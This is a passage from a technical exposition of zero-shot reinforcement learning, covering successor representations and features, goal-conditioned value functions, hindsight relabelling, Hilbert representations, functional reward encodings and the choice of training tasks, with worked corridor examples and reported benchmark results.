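In one respect a changed reward is the easier problem. Fix a policy, and let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities that the agent goes from one state to another in one step under that policy. Let $r$ be the list of expected rewards for the step taken from each state, and $V$ the list of values. The step-by-step rule for values then takes the form

$$V = r + \gamma P V$$

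Moving the last term to the left gives $(I - \gamma P)V = r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the matrix in brackets has an inverse, so

$$V = Mr, \qquad M = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots$$

$M$ is the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993. The entry $M(s,s')$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ by an agent that starts in $s$, counting the start. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, begin counting one step later and attach each reward to the state entered, which gives the same values. They describe $M$ as a compilation of the transition matrix. It stores precomputed long-run sums rather than the individual transitions.

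An agent that walks at random in the corridor, starting from cell 3, has expected discounted visits to cells 2, 3 and 4 of 0.756, 1.681 and 0.756. If reaching the right-hand end gives a reward of 1, a step from cell 4 gives an average reward of 0.5, so the value of cell 3 is $0.756 \times 0.5 = 0.378$. If the owner raises that reward to 3 and sets a penalty of 1 at the left-hand end, we can calculate the new value from the same expected visits, without running the agent again: $0.756 \times 1.5 - 0.756 \times 0.5 = 0.756$.

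Writing $r'$, $P'$, $M'$ and $V'$ for the quantities after a change, and keeping the policy fixed, the effects of a new reward and of new dynamics are respectively

$$V' - V = M(r' - r) \qquad \text{and} \qquad V' - V = \gamma M'(P' - P)V$$

The left-hand formula uses the old $M$, while the right-hand one uses $M'$, which depends on the new dynamics through another matrix inverse. So blocking one door can change the expected number of visits to rooms throughout the building.

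A policy that always walks right shows the difference in numbers. It earns 0.9 in context $R$ and 0 in context $L$. Under a reward halfway between the two, with 0.5 at each end, it earns 0.45, exactly the average. Now keep the reward at the right-hand end and make the floor slippery, so that each move succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The return is

$$\frac{0.9\,p^2}{(0.1 + 0.9p)^2}$$

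which is 0.9 for $p = 1$ and 0 for $p = 0$. Halfway between, at $p = 0.5$, it is 0.74. Averaging the results from a perfect floor and an impassable one would give the wrong answer.

However, this linearity holds only for a fixed policy. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) cautions that the optimal policy also changes with the reward, and that the successor representation alone doesn't straightforwardly supply the new one. The matrix for the agent that always walks right has a zero for visits to cell 2, so it correctly gives that policy a value of 0 in context $L$, but it doesn't show that walking left would be better.

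The random walker's matrix is more useful. In context $L$ it gives cell 2 a value of 0.670 and cell 4 a value of 0.170, so an agent that looks one step ahead turns left. Looking one step ahead produces the optimal policy in this corridor, but in general one round of policy improvement may not be enough. Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues developed, extend the same separation of reward and dynamics to problems with too many states for a matrix.

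The best achievable value, $\max_\pi M_\pi r$, is a maximum of linear functions of the reward, so it is generally not linear itself. If the right-hand end of the corridor gives a reward of $a$ and the left-hand end gives $b$, neither of them negative, the best return is $0.9 \times \max(a,b)$. An informed policy gets this maximum in each context and averages 0.9. An uninformed policy can only maximise return for the average reward, $a = b = 0.5$, and gets 0.45. The loss arises entirely because the best policy changes between contexts.

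### Putting the goal into the state

One might object that reward variation isn't a separate category, because the goal can be treated as part of the state. Kirk and colleagues define the context as part of the state, and *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) likewise treats learning with many goals as a special case of a contextual process. In the corridor, "cell 3, goal right" and "cell 3, goal left" would then be different states. Changing the goal would change the state but not the reward function, and one policy could be optimal in both states.

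Formally, adding the context to the state restores unchanged optimality. Irpan and Song describe this method, although they call it conceptual and impractical. It also works for changed gravity or a reversed motor, so it isn't specific to changed rewards.

But including the goal in the state doesn't show the learner which goals call for similar behaviour. An agent can walk from cell 3 to cell 4, so what it learns about the value of one feeds into the value of the other. No action leads from "cell 3, goal right" to "cell 3, goal left", because the goal stays fixed throughout an episode. Anything the learner carries over from one goal to another therefore has to come from how the input describes those goals.

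An agent that starts in cell 50 of a 100-cell corridor needs the same first 20 moves to reach a goal in cell 70 or cell 71, and the opposite moves to reach a goal in cell 30. If the network receives the goal as a cell number, it can learn to go right whenever that number is larger than the agent's cell number. If it instead receives a list of 100 switches, one per cell, with only the goal's switch on, any two goals differ by the same amount. The switch for a goal that never occurred in training was always off, so the network had no chance to learn what to do when it is on.

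Bobrin and colleagues found the same difficulty with layouts. They gave one agent a switch for each environment, which identified the context perfectly. It scored 0.90 on the training layouts of the four-room grid and 0.10 on new ones. In the windy ant environment, it scored 780 in the training winds and 50 in new ones. The agent that got its vector from observed transitions scored 740 and 640. These experiments changed the dynamics and not the goal, but they show that a formally complete state can be useless outside the training set.

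The network's structure also affects generalisation. Beukman and colleagues compared two designs that received the same information. The usual design joins the context to the state in one long input. In the other, a second network reads the context and generates some of the weights that process the state. This design generalised better to new dynamics and was less sensitive to irrelevant variables in the context.

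### Why augmentation and randomisation don't carry over directly

Two standard ways of improving generalisation can fail when the reward changes. The first, data augmentation, trains the network on altered copies of its observations. The designer crops or recolours an image and keeps the original action or value as the target, assuming that the alteration doesn't affect it. This assumption can be wrong even for images. Mirroring a photograph of a cat is harmless, but mirroring a picture of the corridor swaps left and right, so the correct action changes too. Recolouring is harmless if the reward doesn't depend on colour, but it can make the target wrong if the task is to fetch the red parcel.

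When the goal changes, the designer generally can't keep the old target. Replacing "goal right" with "goal left" in the input makes the recorded action wrong, and finding the correct action requires solving the new task. Kirk and colleagues' survey lists no augmentation method that its developers had evaluated on changed rewards.

The information a network can safely ignore also depends on the reward. *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) describes an environment in which moving right is optimal everywhere. A representation used only to choose the best action can treat all states as identical. One that must also predict future reward has to distinguish the columns, but can still merge the states within each column. If the goal then moves to the top row, both representations lack the information the agent needs.

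Domain randomisation trains the policy in many randomly varied environments, in the hope that they will cover the conditions it meets later. This often makes sense for changes in friction or gravity. A cautious gait may work tolerably on every floor, and a policy with memory can detect which floor it is on. Irpan and Song cite a 2018 experiment by Peng and colleagues in which a recurrent network (one that carries information from step to step) trained under random dynamics came to encode the physical parameters in its internal state.

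Randomising the reward helps a policy much less if it receives neither the goal nor its rewards as input. Such a policy can only learn what is best for the average reward, even if it trains on a thousand random goals. Varied rewards become useful once the policy also receives a description of each episode's reward.

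## Describing the reward to the policy and choosing the rewards to train on

The simplest way to describe a reward is to name a goal, the state the agent should reach. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single network to estimate values for many goals, including goals it had never seen.

### One value function for many goals

A universal value function $V(s,g)$ gives the value of state $s$ to an agent pursuing goal $g$. One way to train it is by regression on known values, minimising the squared error. Schaul and colleagues instead put the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They factorised the table, giving each state and each goal a short vector so that the inner product of a state vector and a goal vector approximates the corresponding entry. They then trained one network to compute the state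 vectors from descriptions of the states, and another to compute the goal vectors from descriptions of the goals. This took about a tenth as many training steps as direct regression.

At test time, the second network can compute a vector for a goal that had no column in the table. In the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, each goal was to eat a particular pellet, described by its position on the screen. A network built from the value functions of 29 pellets approximated the value functions of five others.

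The network can also learn directly from experience, by Q-learning with a randomly chosen goal for each transition. But most goals are hard to reach by accident, so nearly all the experience ends in failure. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) solved this by relabelling the goals. Suppose the delivery robot sets out for flat 12 and ends up at flat 7. With a reward of −1 for every step on which the goal isn't met, the trip earns only −1s and contains almost no information about how to reach flat 12, but it does show how to reach flat 7. The algorithm therefore stores each transition twice, once with the original goal and once with flat 7 as the goal, and recalculates the reward for the second copy.

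Swapping goals in this way is valid for Q-learning, although it would ruin a dataset for cloning if the new goal were chosen arbitrarily. The goal influences which actions the agent chooses but not where those actions lead, so the recorded transition is still true under any goal. Q-learning needs only the correct reward and the next state, even if the recorded action was a poor one.

Andrychowicz and colleagues showed the effect in a puzzle where each action flips one bit in a row of $n$ bits and the goal is to reach a particular pattern. A standard Q-learning method solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits, and with relabelling it easily solved the puzzle for up to 50.

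In their formulation, a goal can be any yes-or-no condition on the state, such as "the box is within a few centimetres of this point". Such a goal still cannot express most of what a reward function can, including a 4-point penalty for using the lift, a preference for moving fast, or a compromise between two destinations. The highest-scoring state in the dataset could serve as the goal, but the agent would then ignore every reward along the way.

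### Directions as tasks: Hilbert representations

Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, extended goal-reaching to a wider set of rewards by first drawing a map of the environment. Their method, HILP, learns a function $\phi$ that assigns a point to every state, so that the straight-line distance between two points equals the smallest number of steps between the two states:

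$$d^*(s,g) = \lVert \phi(s) - \phi(g) \rVert$$

Two rooms that share a wall are far apart on this map if the only door is at the other end of the corridor.

The method learns the map $\phi$ from unlabelled recordings by training a goal-conditioned value function. If the reward is $-1$ for every step before the goal, the optimal value is minus the distance to the goal, so Park and colleagues set $V(s,g) = -\lVert \phi(s) - \phi(g) \rVert$ and train it towards $-1 + \gamma V(s',g)$. The loss is a squared error that gives more weight to estimates that are too low, as in IQL, and the goals come from relabelled recordings.

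A second stage trains a policy $\pi(a|s,z)$, where the task vector $z$ is a direction on the map. The training reward is the progress made in that direction:

$$r_z(s,s') = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)\cdot z$$

In the five-cell corridor, the map can be the cell number, so the task vector $z = +1$ means "go right" and $z = -1$ means "go left".

To reach a goal at test time, the agent points $z$ from its current position towards the goal and updates it as it moves. For any other reward, linear regression finds the $z$ whose reward $r_z$ best fits the given reward on a sample of recorded transitions, and the agent keeps that $z$ throughout.

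The regression can fail in the corridor. Suppose the reward is 1 for entering the middle cell and 0 otherwise, and the sample contains every possible move once. Half of the rewarded moves go right and half go left, so the best-fitting $z$ is 0, which specifies no direction. The goal rule handles this task because it points right from cell 2 and left from cell 4.

The map can also be wrong. Its distances are the same in both directions, but a robot may take one step to go through a door that locks behind it and twenty steps to get back. Even without one-way doors, an exact map may not exist. Take four rooms in a ring, A, B, C and D, with neighbours one step apart and opposite rooms two steps apart. Since A and C are two apart and B is one from each, B must lie halfway between them. So must D, which puts B and D at the same point, although they should be two apart. Park and colleagues prove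 that moving straight towards the goal is optimal if the errors of the map and of the policy's movements are small enough. They regard the learned map as an approximation, so they don't use its distances as values when they train the policy, but learn new values from the directional rewards in the second stage.

HILP had the best overall score of nine methods on simulated walking, running and reaching tasks, across four robots and four datasets for each. A policy trained only to reach goals did much worse, even though its goal was the highest-scoring recorded state. Methods specialised for goal-reaching still did better than HILP at reaching goals in mazes. With a four-legged robot in a large maze, HILP scored 46 and goal-conditioned IQL scored 56. In a larger maze, they scored 21 and 41. HILP's scores in the two mazes rose to 65 and 59 when it chose a recorded state roughly halfway to the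 goal and headed there first, repeating the halving three times. That step is a form of planning, which Di Ventura and colleagues exclude from zero-shot reinforcement learning.

### Reward functions as samples: functional reward encoding

*Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) removed the requirement that rewards be linear in some set of features. Its method, functional reward encoding (FRE), describes a reward with a handful of examples, each a state with its score. A transformer compresses the examples into a task vector $z$, and their order doesn't affect the result.

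Training the encoder requires a supply of made-up reward functions. For each one, the algorithm scores a random set of recorded states, encodes them as $z$, and has a second network predict the rewards of *other* states from $z$. If $\hat r(s,z)$ is the prediction, the loss is

$$\sum_k \big(\hat r(s_k,z) - r(s_k)\big)^2 + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p(z \mid \text{examples}) \,\Vert\, \mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

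The first term favours a $z$ that captures the whole reward function, since the states whose rewards are predicted differ from those encoded. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps $z$ compact by penalising its distribution's divergence from a standard normal. Once the encoder has converged, its weights stay fixed and IQL trains a policy $\pi(a|s,z)$ on reward functions from the same source. At test time, someone labels 32 states with rewards, the encoder turns them into $z$, and the policy uses $z$ to choose actions.

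The made-up rewards came in equal parts from three families: goals at random recorded states, random linear functions of the state, and small neural networks with random weights. On a scale from 0 to 100, FRE averaged 57 over maze, locomotion and kitchen tasks. The forward-backward method averaged 24 and a successor-feature method 18, although both received 5,120 scored states at test time. However, training one policy for everything can lower performance on particular tasks. When the task was to move at a given speed, the forward-backward method scored 64 with a two-legged walker and 51 with a running robot, while FRE scored 34 and 20. Goal-conditioned IQL reached the running robot's goals every time, while FRE reached them 58% of the time.

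FRE can describe a reward only as well as the examples do, so the examples have to include the states that matter. If the rewarding states make up 1% of the dataset, 32 states drawn at random will miss them all with probability $0.99^{32}$, or about 72%, and the encoder then receives the same zeros as it would for a task with no reward. FRE also cannot describe a reward that depends on history, such as "visit every floor once", unless the state records which floors have been visited. Nor is it guaranteed to produce a useful $z$ for a reward unlike anything in the three families, and Frans and colleagues call their choice of families somewhat ad hoc.

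Di Ventura and colleagues point out a further problem with giving the policy a task vector. Different reward functions can require identical behaviour, so the vector can contain distinctions that the policy doesn't need, such as the scale of the rewards.

### Instructions in words

A person can also describe the task in ordinary language. Frans and colleagues note that earlier multi-task methods sometimes gave the policy a language embedding, a vector that a network computes from a sentence. "Take this to flat 12 and stay out of the lobby" combines a destination with a prohibition, which a single goal state cannot do. The speaker also doesn't need to know how the robot represents states. If the network has already learned from a large body of text, it can give "bring" and "take" similar vectors before the robot has received either instruction.

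But an instruction in words doesn't assign a number to each step, so to train the policy, someone must pair each instruction with a reward function, a test of success or a demonstration. Some of the content of a reward function is also hard to put into words. For example, a penalty of 4 points for entering the lobby determines exactly how long a detour is acceptable, which the instruction "Stay out of the lobby" leaves open.

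"Unseen instruction" can mean different things in a test. Suppose the training instructions include "take the red parcel to flat 12" and "take the blue parcel to flat 7". "Bring the red parcel to flat 12" is a new sentence with the same reward as the first, so success shows only that the system can handle a synonym. "Take the blue parcel to flat 12" specifies a new reward made of familiar parts. "Take the red parcel to the roof" requires the policy to connect a word with a place that no training instruction mentioned, and knowing from text what a roof is doesn't supply the route. A single success rate for all three sentences would be a poor measure of generalisation to new rewards. A fair test measures success separately for each kind of instruction, and by the resulting state rather than by whether the behaviour looks plausible.

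### Choosing rewards without knowing the test

All of these methods need training tasks that are chosen before the real task is known. Frans and colleagues tested their choice by training policies on every combination of the three families with the same total budget. The policy trained on all three had the highest total score, even though it was trained on only a third as many goals as the goals-only policy.

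Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, treats the choice mathematically. Let $\beta$ be a prior, a probability distribution over the rewards that might come up. Let $\Phi(r)$ be the task vector for reward $r$, and $\pi_z$ the policy for task vector $z$. What a zero-shot method should minimise is then its expected loss at test time:

$$\ell_\beta(\Phi,\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[V_r^{\pi_{\Phi(r)}}(s_0)\right]$$

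The loss is minus the average return over random rewards and starting states. Researchers usually train on some other objective because they don't know the true distribution of tasks. Ollivier proves that an algorithm can minimise this loss directly for several deliberately uninformative priors. The white-noise prior draws each state's reward independently. A smoother prior makes the rewards of successive states similar. Other priors place rewards at one random goal or at several, with random positive or negative weights.

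A task vector of 50 numbers cannot distinguish every reward function on thousands of states, so many rewards share the same vector. As with the lift charge that varied from day to day, the best policy for a vector is the one that is optimal for the average of the rewards that share it. Suppose the vector comes from fitting the reward with a list of features $\phi(s)$, such as speed or height. Under the white-noise prior, the average is then exactly

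$$r_z(s) = \phi(s)\cdot z$$

Successor features and forward-backward representations use rewards of this form. If the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, Ollivier's result also implies that all directions of $z$ are equally likely, so the common practice of training on random directions is right for white-noise rewards. Real tasks rarely have such rewards. For example, a reward for walking forwards doesn't vary randomly from one posture to the next.

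Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, show how much random directions can cost. Let $\psi^\pi$ be the expected discounted sum of the features that policy $\pi$ collects. Its return on task $z$ is $\psi^\pi \cdot z$. Training can identify the better policies only if their returns differ, so consider the variance of return across policies. With $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of $\psi^\pi$, the variance on a given task is $z^\top \Sigma z$. Averaged over random directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, it is

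$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[z^\top \Sigma z\right] = \frac{\text{trace}(\Sigma)}{d}$$

because each coordinate of $z$ has an average square of $1/d$.

Suppose a robot's behaviours differ along only three dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each. The average variance between policies is $3/50 = 0.06$ with 50 features and 0.003 with 1,000. Most random tasks reward combinations of features that the robot cannot produce, so every policy scores about the same on them. Bendib and colleagues call this signal dilution. Their proof that the variance goes to zero assumes that each added feature contributes less and less variation in behaviour. The proof doesn't cover training noise, and a weak signal does harm only if that noise is large by comparison.

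Their remedy takes the tasks from the dataset. The algorithm cuts out a stretch of recording $\tau$ of random length, adds up its discounted features, and scales the sum to length 1:

$$z_\tau = \frac{\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)}{\left\lVert \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \right\rVert}$$

This direction gives the recorded stretch a higher score than any other. The stretch shows that the body can move in roughly that direction, though it may not be the best way to perform that task. The algorithm collects 10,000 such vectors, fits a smooth distribution (a mixture of Gaussians) to them, and draws the training tasks from it. The rest of the training procedure stays the same.

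Bendib and colleagues applied this to seven methods, including forward-backward representations, on three simulated robots with four test tasks each, such as walking, running and jumping. Performance rose by 20% on average. It improved in 13 of 15 comparisons and was about the same in the other two. As the number of features grew to 750 and 1,000, methods with random directions came close to complete failure on two of the robots, while those with tasks from the data stayed fairly stable. A separate comparison shows where the gain comes from:

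| Source of training tasks | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole recordings | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Stretches of recordings | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Smooth distribution fitted to stretches | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Whole recordings make poor tasks because they mix several behaviours, and the quadruped's recordings mostly show it failing after it has fallen over. Using stretches of the recordings directly as tasks gives less than half of the full gain for Cheetah and Walker. Much of the benefit therefore comes from adding tasks that fall between the recorded ones.

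### When features fit the prior too well

Ollivier's loss can also train the features, which have been fixed so far. Training then alternates between improving each policy $\pi_z$ on the reward $\phi(s)\cdot z$ and raising $\phi(s)\cdot z$ at the states that $\pi_z$ visits. The drawback is that small differences in reward tend to grow, because a state with a slightly higher reward gets more visits, which raise its reward further.

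Suppose the robot can go to any room in a 100-room building and stay there. Each room's reward per step is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and the robot may use only one feature. Ollivier proves that the best single feature is positive in one room, negative in another and zero in the remaining 98. The robot compares the rewards of those two rooms and goes to the better one, for an expected reward of 0.56. A natural alternative might be +1 in the east wing and −1 in the west wing, with 50 rooms in each. The robot would then learn which wing is better on average, but a room in that wing has an expected reward of only 0.08.

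The narrow feature is better under this prior, but it is useless for deliveries because the task vector is 0 when the only reward is in one of the other 98 rooms. A feature that numbers the rooms would give each delivery its own task vector, and Ollivier notes that this is sufficient for a prior made up only of goals.

The problem remains under a smoother prior, but the two chosen rooms are further apart, because neighbouring rooms now have similar rewards and checking both would be wasteful. The analysis holds for any Gaussian prior when the agent can reach and stay in every state and the discount factor is close to 1. Ollivier concludes that such features indicate a mismatch between the prior and the tasks people care about, and proposes mixing priors, for example white noise with random goals. Because the loss is linear in the prior, training can alternate between them. Ollivier does not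 test how much this helps and calls the extent of the benefit unclear.

Experiments on mixing reward families have given different results. Frans and colleagues got their highest total from a mixture of families, but when Bendib and colleagues mixed random directions back into the tasks from the data, performance generally fell as their share rose. The difference probably comes from the tests. Frans and colleagues scored their policies on goals, directions, set paths and kitchen tasks, so each family was useful for some of the tests. Bendib and colleagues tested only locomotion, in the kind of movement their datasets probably contained.

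### Interpolation and extrapolation

Giving the policy a description of the reward relies on what *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) calls the "interpolation power of a function approximator". An unseen reward can lie between the training rewards or well outside them, and Schaul and colleagues tested both cases. In a small grid world with deadly lava, they trained on a random half of all possible goals and tested on the other half. Every test goal had training goals nearby, and the policies were of useful quality. In a building of four rooms, they trained on goals in three rooms and tested on goals in the fourth. The policy scored 24%, where random actions score 0% and optimal actions score 100%. It reached even this score only because the network had seen the fourth room's cells as states and used the same features to describe states and goals.

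For FRE, a new goal in the same maze or a new direction of travel is interpolation, since the training families contain rewards of the same form. No family was designed to produce rewards for walking in a loop or along the edges of the maze, although random networks may come close. FRE scored between 60 and 67 on these paths, with large differences between training runs, and 49 on new goals, so an unfamiliar form doesn't by itself make a reward harder. It scored 21 on rewards made from random noise.

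With task vectors, whether a test reward requires interpolation or extrapolation depends on how the designer draws the vectors. Random directions cover the whole sphere, so every test direction technically lies among the training directions. But in 50 dimensions two random directions are typically almost at right angles, so the nearest training task may have little in common with the test. Vectors drawn from a dataset lie much closer together, in a smaller region. A test reward inside that region has many close neighbours to interpolate between, while one outside it requires extrapolation. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours which are possible but rare in the data may be underrepresented. If the robot crossed the lobby on every recorded trip, the recordings would produce many tasks that reward being in the lobby and few that penalise it. "Stay out of the lobby" would then be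 extrapolation, even if every cell of the building appeared in the data.

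## Successor features for rewards built from shared features

A policy network that takes a task vector as input must learn from its training tasks how a new vector should change its behaviour. If all the rewards of interest are weighted sums of the same few features, the agent can calculate part of that change instead.

Take a delivery robot whose rewards depend on three events: delivering the parcel, entering the lift and stepping into the lobby. One owner sets 10, −4 and 0 points for them, another 10, 0 and −2. The events are the features $\phi(s,a,s')$, the points are the weights $w$, and the reward is $\phi(s,a,s')\cdot w$. Barreto and colleagues defined the successor features of a policy as the discounted sum of each feature that it can expect to collect after a given first action:

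$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum, and the policy's Q-value is simply

$$Q^\pi_w(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$$

Barreto and colleagues give an example of a producer whose production line stays the same while its prices vary. The producer needs only the new price list to find its new revenue.

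Successor features obey the same kind of step-by-step rule (a Bellman equation) as ordinary values:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

Any method that learns Q-values for a policy can also learn successor features by treating each feature as the reward and learning one value function per feature. The successor representation is essentially the special case with a separate feature for every state.

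### Combining stored policies

Knowing what the old policies would earn under new weights doesn't yet give the agent a new policy. Barreto and colleagues get one by generalised policy improvement. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of its stored policies:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w$$

The resulting policy is provably at least as good as the best stored policy from every state. It can be better than all of them because the agent chooses again at every step and can rely on a different stored policy each time. If the value estimates are off by at most $\epsilon$, the new policy's value can fall below that of the best stored policy by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

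In the five-cell corridor, with $\gamma = 0.9$, let the features be "entered left end" and "entered right end", and store two policies, always left and always right. Their successor features from cell 3 are:

| Stored policy | First step left | First step right |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | (0, 0.729) | (0, 0.9) |
| Always left | (0.9, 0) | (0.729, 0) |

The always-right policy normally enters the right end on its second step. If the first step is to the left, it enters on the fourth step instead, so the discount is $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

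Suppose the new weights are $(1,-1)$, a reward at the left end and a penalty at the right. In the order of the table, the values are −0.729 and −0.9 for the always-right policy, and 0.9 and 0.729 for the always-left policy. The highest value is 0.9, so the agent goes left, which is correct.

With weights $(-1,-1)$, both ends carry a penalty, so both stored policies are bad. In cell 3, both actions now have a value of −0.729, because either can delay the penalty until the fourth step. If the agent goes left to cell 2, another step left gives a reward of −1 immediately, while turning back has a value of −0.81, so it returns to cell 3. It keeps walking back and forth and never reaches an end. Its return is 0, the best possible, whereas either stored policy would have given a return of −0.9.

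Barreto and colleagues tested this in a simulated building with four rooms, where the points for three classes of object changed 250 times. Their agent's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing old policies. The agent kept learning during each task, so this was faster adaptation rather than zero-shot performance. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions, and its performance on the other 8 also improved. The features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already supplied those needed for the test tasks.

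### A reward the features cannot express

If the corridor agent now earns 1 point each time it steps into cell 3, neither feature registers the rewarded event. The moves they do register earn nothing, so linear regression gives weights of $(0,0)$, much as it did with HILP's directions. Every action then gets a value of 0 under both stored policies, and the agent chooses among them arbitrarily. An agent that breaks the ties at random earns 0.76 on average, and one that breaks them by going right earns nothing. Walking back and forth through cell 3 would earn $0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots = 4.74$.

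The agent can behave this way, since the weights $(-1,-1)$ produced exactly this behaviour. But regression fits weights to reproduce the reward, and $(-1,-1)$ does not reproduce it.

Adding a third feature, "entered cell 3", solves the problem without any new policies. After a first step left, the always-right policy now has successor features $(0, 0.729, 0.9)$, because it passes through cell 3 on its way back. With weights $(0,0,1)$, the agent steps out of cell 3 and then returns, because turning back is worth 1 and going on is worth nothing. This works even though the stored policies pass through cell 3 only by accident.

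### How much the method can lose

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, proved a bound that also covers rewards outside the features. Let $w$ be the fitted weights and $w_j$ the weights for which stored policy $j$ is optimal. Let $\phi_{max}$ be the greatest length of a feature vector and $\epsilon$ the largest error in the estimated values. In terms of the weights, the loss under the true reward $r$ satisfies

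$$\lVert Q^*_r - Q^\pi_r \rVert_\infty \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{max}\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \lVert r - \phi\cdot w\rVert_\infty + \epsilon\right)$$

The term with the minimum is the distance to the nearest training task. Distant training tasks don't increase it, so a designer can add policies across the space of weights until every possible task has a close neighbour. The next term, the misfit, is the largest difference between the true reward and its linear approximation. Only better features can reduce it, not more stored policies or longer training. The last term, $\epsilon$, is the learning error, which comes from limited data and imperfect networks.

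Borsa et al. and Di Ventura et al. omit the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$ from the learning error, but it is needed. An error of $\epsilon$ in each estimate can make one action look better than another when it is actually worse by nearly $2\epsilon$, and an agent that picks the worse action at every step loses that amount each time.

The bound is as loose as the one for keeping a fixed policy. In the corridor, the factor is 20. Always going left is optimal for the weights $(1,0)$, which are at distance 1 from $(1,-1)$, so the bound allows a loss of 20 for $(1,-1)$, where the actual loss is 0.

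It is still a useful guide to where errors come from. Di Ventura and colleagues calculated the terms exactly in a four-room grid of 104 cells, using features that indicated which block of cells the agent was in. As they added features, the blocks became smaller and the misfit disappeared. But the weights then had more dimensions, which the same number of stored policies covered more thinly, so there was more loss from having no policy close enough. The total error stayed about the same.

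### One network in place of the stored policies

Storing more and more policies soon becomes impractical. Borsa and colleagues replaced them with universal successor features, a single network $\psi(s,a,z)$ that estimates the successor features of the optimal policy for weights $z$. Given a new task $w$, the agent sets $z = w$ and picks the action with the highest $\psi(s,a,w)\cdot w$.

To train the network, the algorithm takes a transition, draws a random $z$, and moves $\psi(s,a,z)$ towards

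$$\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s',a',z)$$

where $a'$ is the action that currently looks best for $z$. The transition and its features are the same whatever the task, so every transition can help to train the policy for every $z$. The target keeps moving, however, because the policy changes during training. Carvalho and colleagues note that learning is harder still if the features are changing too. Touati and colleagues got better results by training only the product $\psi(s,a,z)\cdot z$, since the policy uses nothing else.

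Setting $z = w$ makes the distance to the nearest training task zero, but the network then has to interpolate between the weights it trained on, which may increase the learning error.

Borsa and colleagues use the example of a traveller who likes coffee and food to show what stored policies can miss. The best café and the best restaurant are easy to find, but finding the places that serve both requires a search, which carries a small penalty. The training tasks reward coffee alone or food alone, so one stored policy goes straight to the best café and the other to the best restaurant. Each would do so even after a search, so searching under either policy only adds the penalty. Generalised policy improvement therefore never searches, although searching would be worthwhile for most mixed tastes. A network trained on random mixtures of the two weights soon came close to optimal behaviour.

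Their larger experiment gave the opposite result. An agent saw a 3D room through a camera and collected four types of object. Each of the four training tasks rewarded one type, and the test tasks used new combinations, some with negative weights, which were absent from training. All the agents did well without further training, and those with universal successor features did better than those with ordinary universal value functions. But evaluating the four training policies under the new weights worked better than using the network's policy for those weights. Adding the new weights as a fifth candidate sometimes lowered the score, probably because the network's estimates for them were unreliable. When Borsa and colleagues drew the training values of $z$ from a wider range, the network's own policy almost caught up, so which approach is better depends on how well training has covered the weights.

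A change in the dynamics invalidates successor features, as it does the successor representation. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) describes the dynamics, like the reward, as a weighted sum of features, and adds terms to the bound for the mismatch between old and new dynamics. In a grid world with unseen combinations of reward and dynamics, the method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6%, against 86.7% for universal successor features.

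### Where the features come from

According to *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), universal successor features are now among the most popular approaches to zero-shot reinforcement learning. Several methods of this type differ mainly in their choice of features.

The designer can use a list of the events that matter as features, as in the delivery example. The 2018 paper by Barreto and colleagues proposes using the rewards of earlier tasks instead. If those rewards are mixtures of some hidden features, and there are enough different rewards, then any other mixture of the hidden features is also a mixture of the rewards. The successor features are then ordinary Q-values, since entry $j$ for policy $i$ is what policy $i$ would earn on task $j$. The two corridor features are the earlier tasks' rewards for reaching the two goals, and they fail on cell 3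 because neither task involved it.

If no tasks are available, the features have to come from unlabelled transitions. Features that describe the state well can still be poor features for rewards. Touati and colleagues found that features from an autoencoder fail in a simple maze. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each state into a few numbers from which a second network can reconstruct it. The state in this maze is the position $(x,y)$, which is already a perfect description, so the autoencoder has nothing to add. But the only rewards linear in these features have the form $ax + by$. Such a reward increases steadily in one direction and is highest at the edge of the maze, so no choice of $a$ and $b$ sends the agent to a goal in the middle.

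Laplacian eigenfunctions are better suited to goals. Training makes the features of successive states more similar, while a penalty keeps the features uncorrelated and equally scaled. The resulting features change slowly along the routes an agent can take.

Take twelve rooms in a ring, numbered $s = 0$ to 11. The two main features are $\cos(2\pi s/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi s/12)$. Regressing a reward for room $g$ on them gives weights proportional to $\cos(2\pi g/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi g/12)$, and the fitted reward is proportional to

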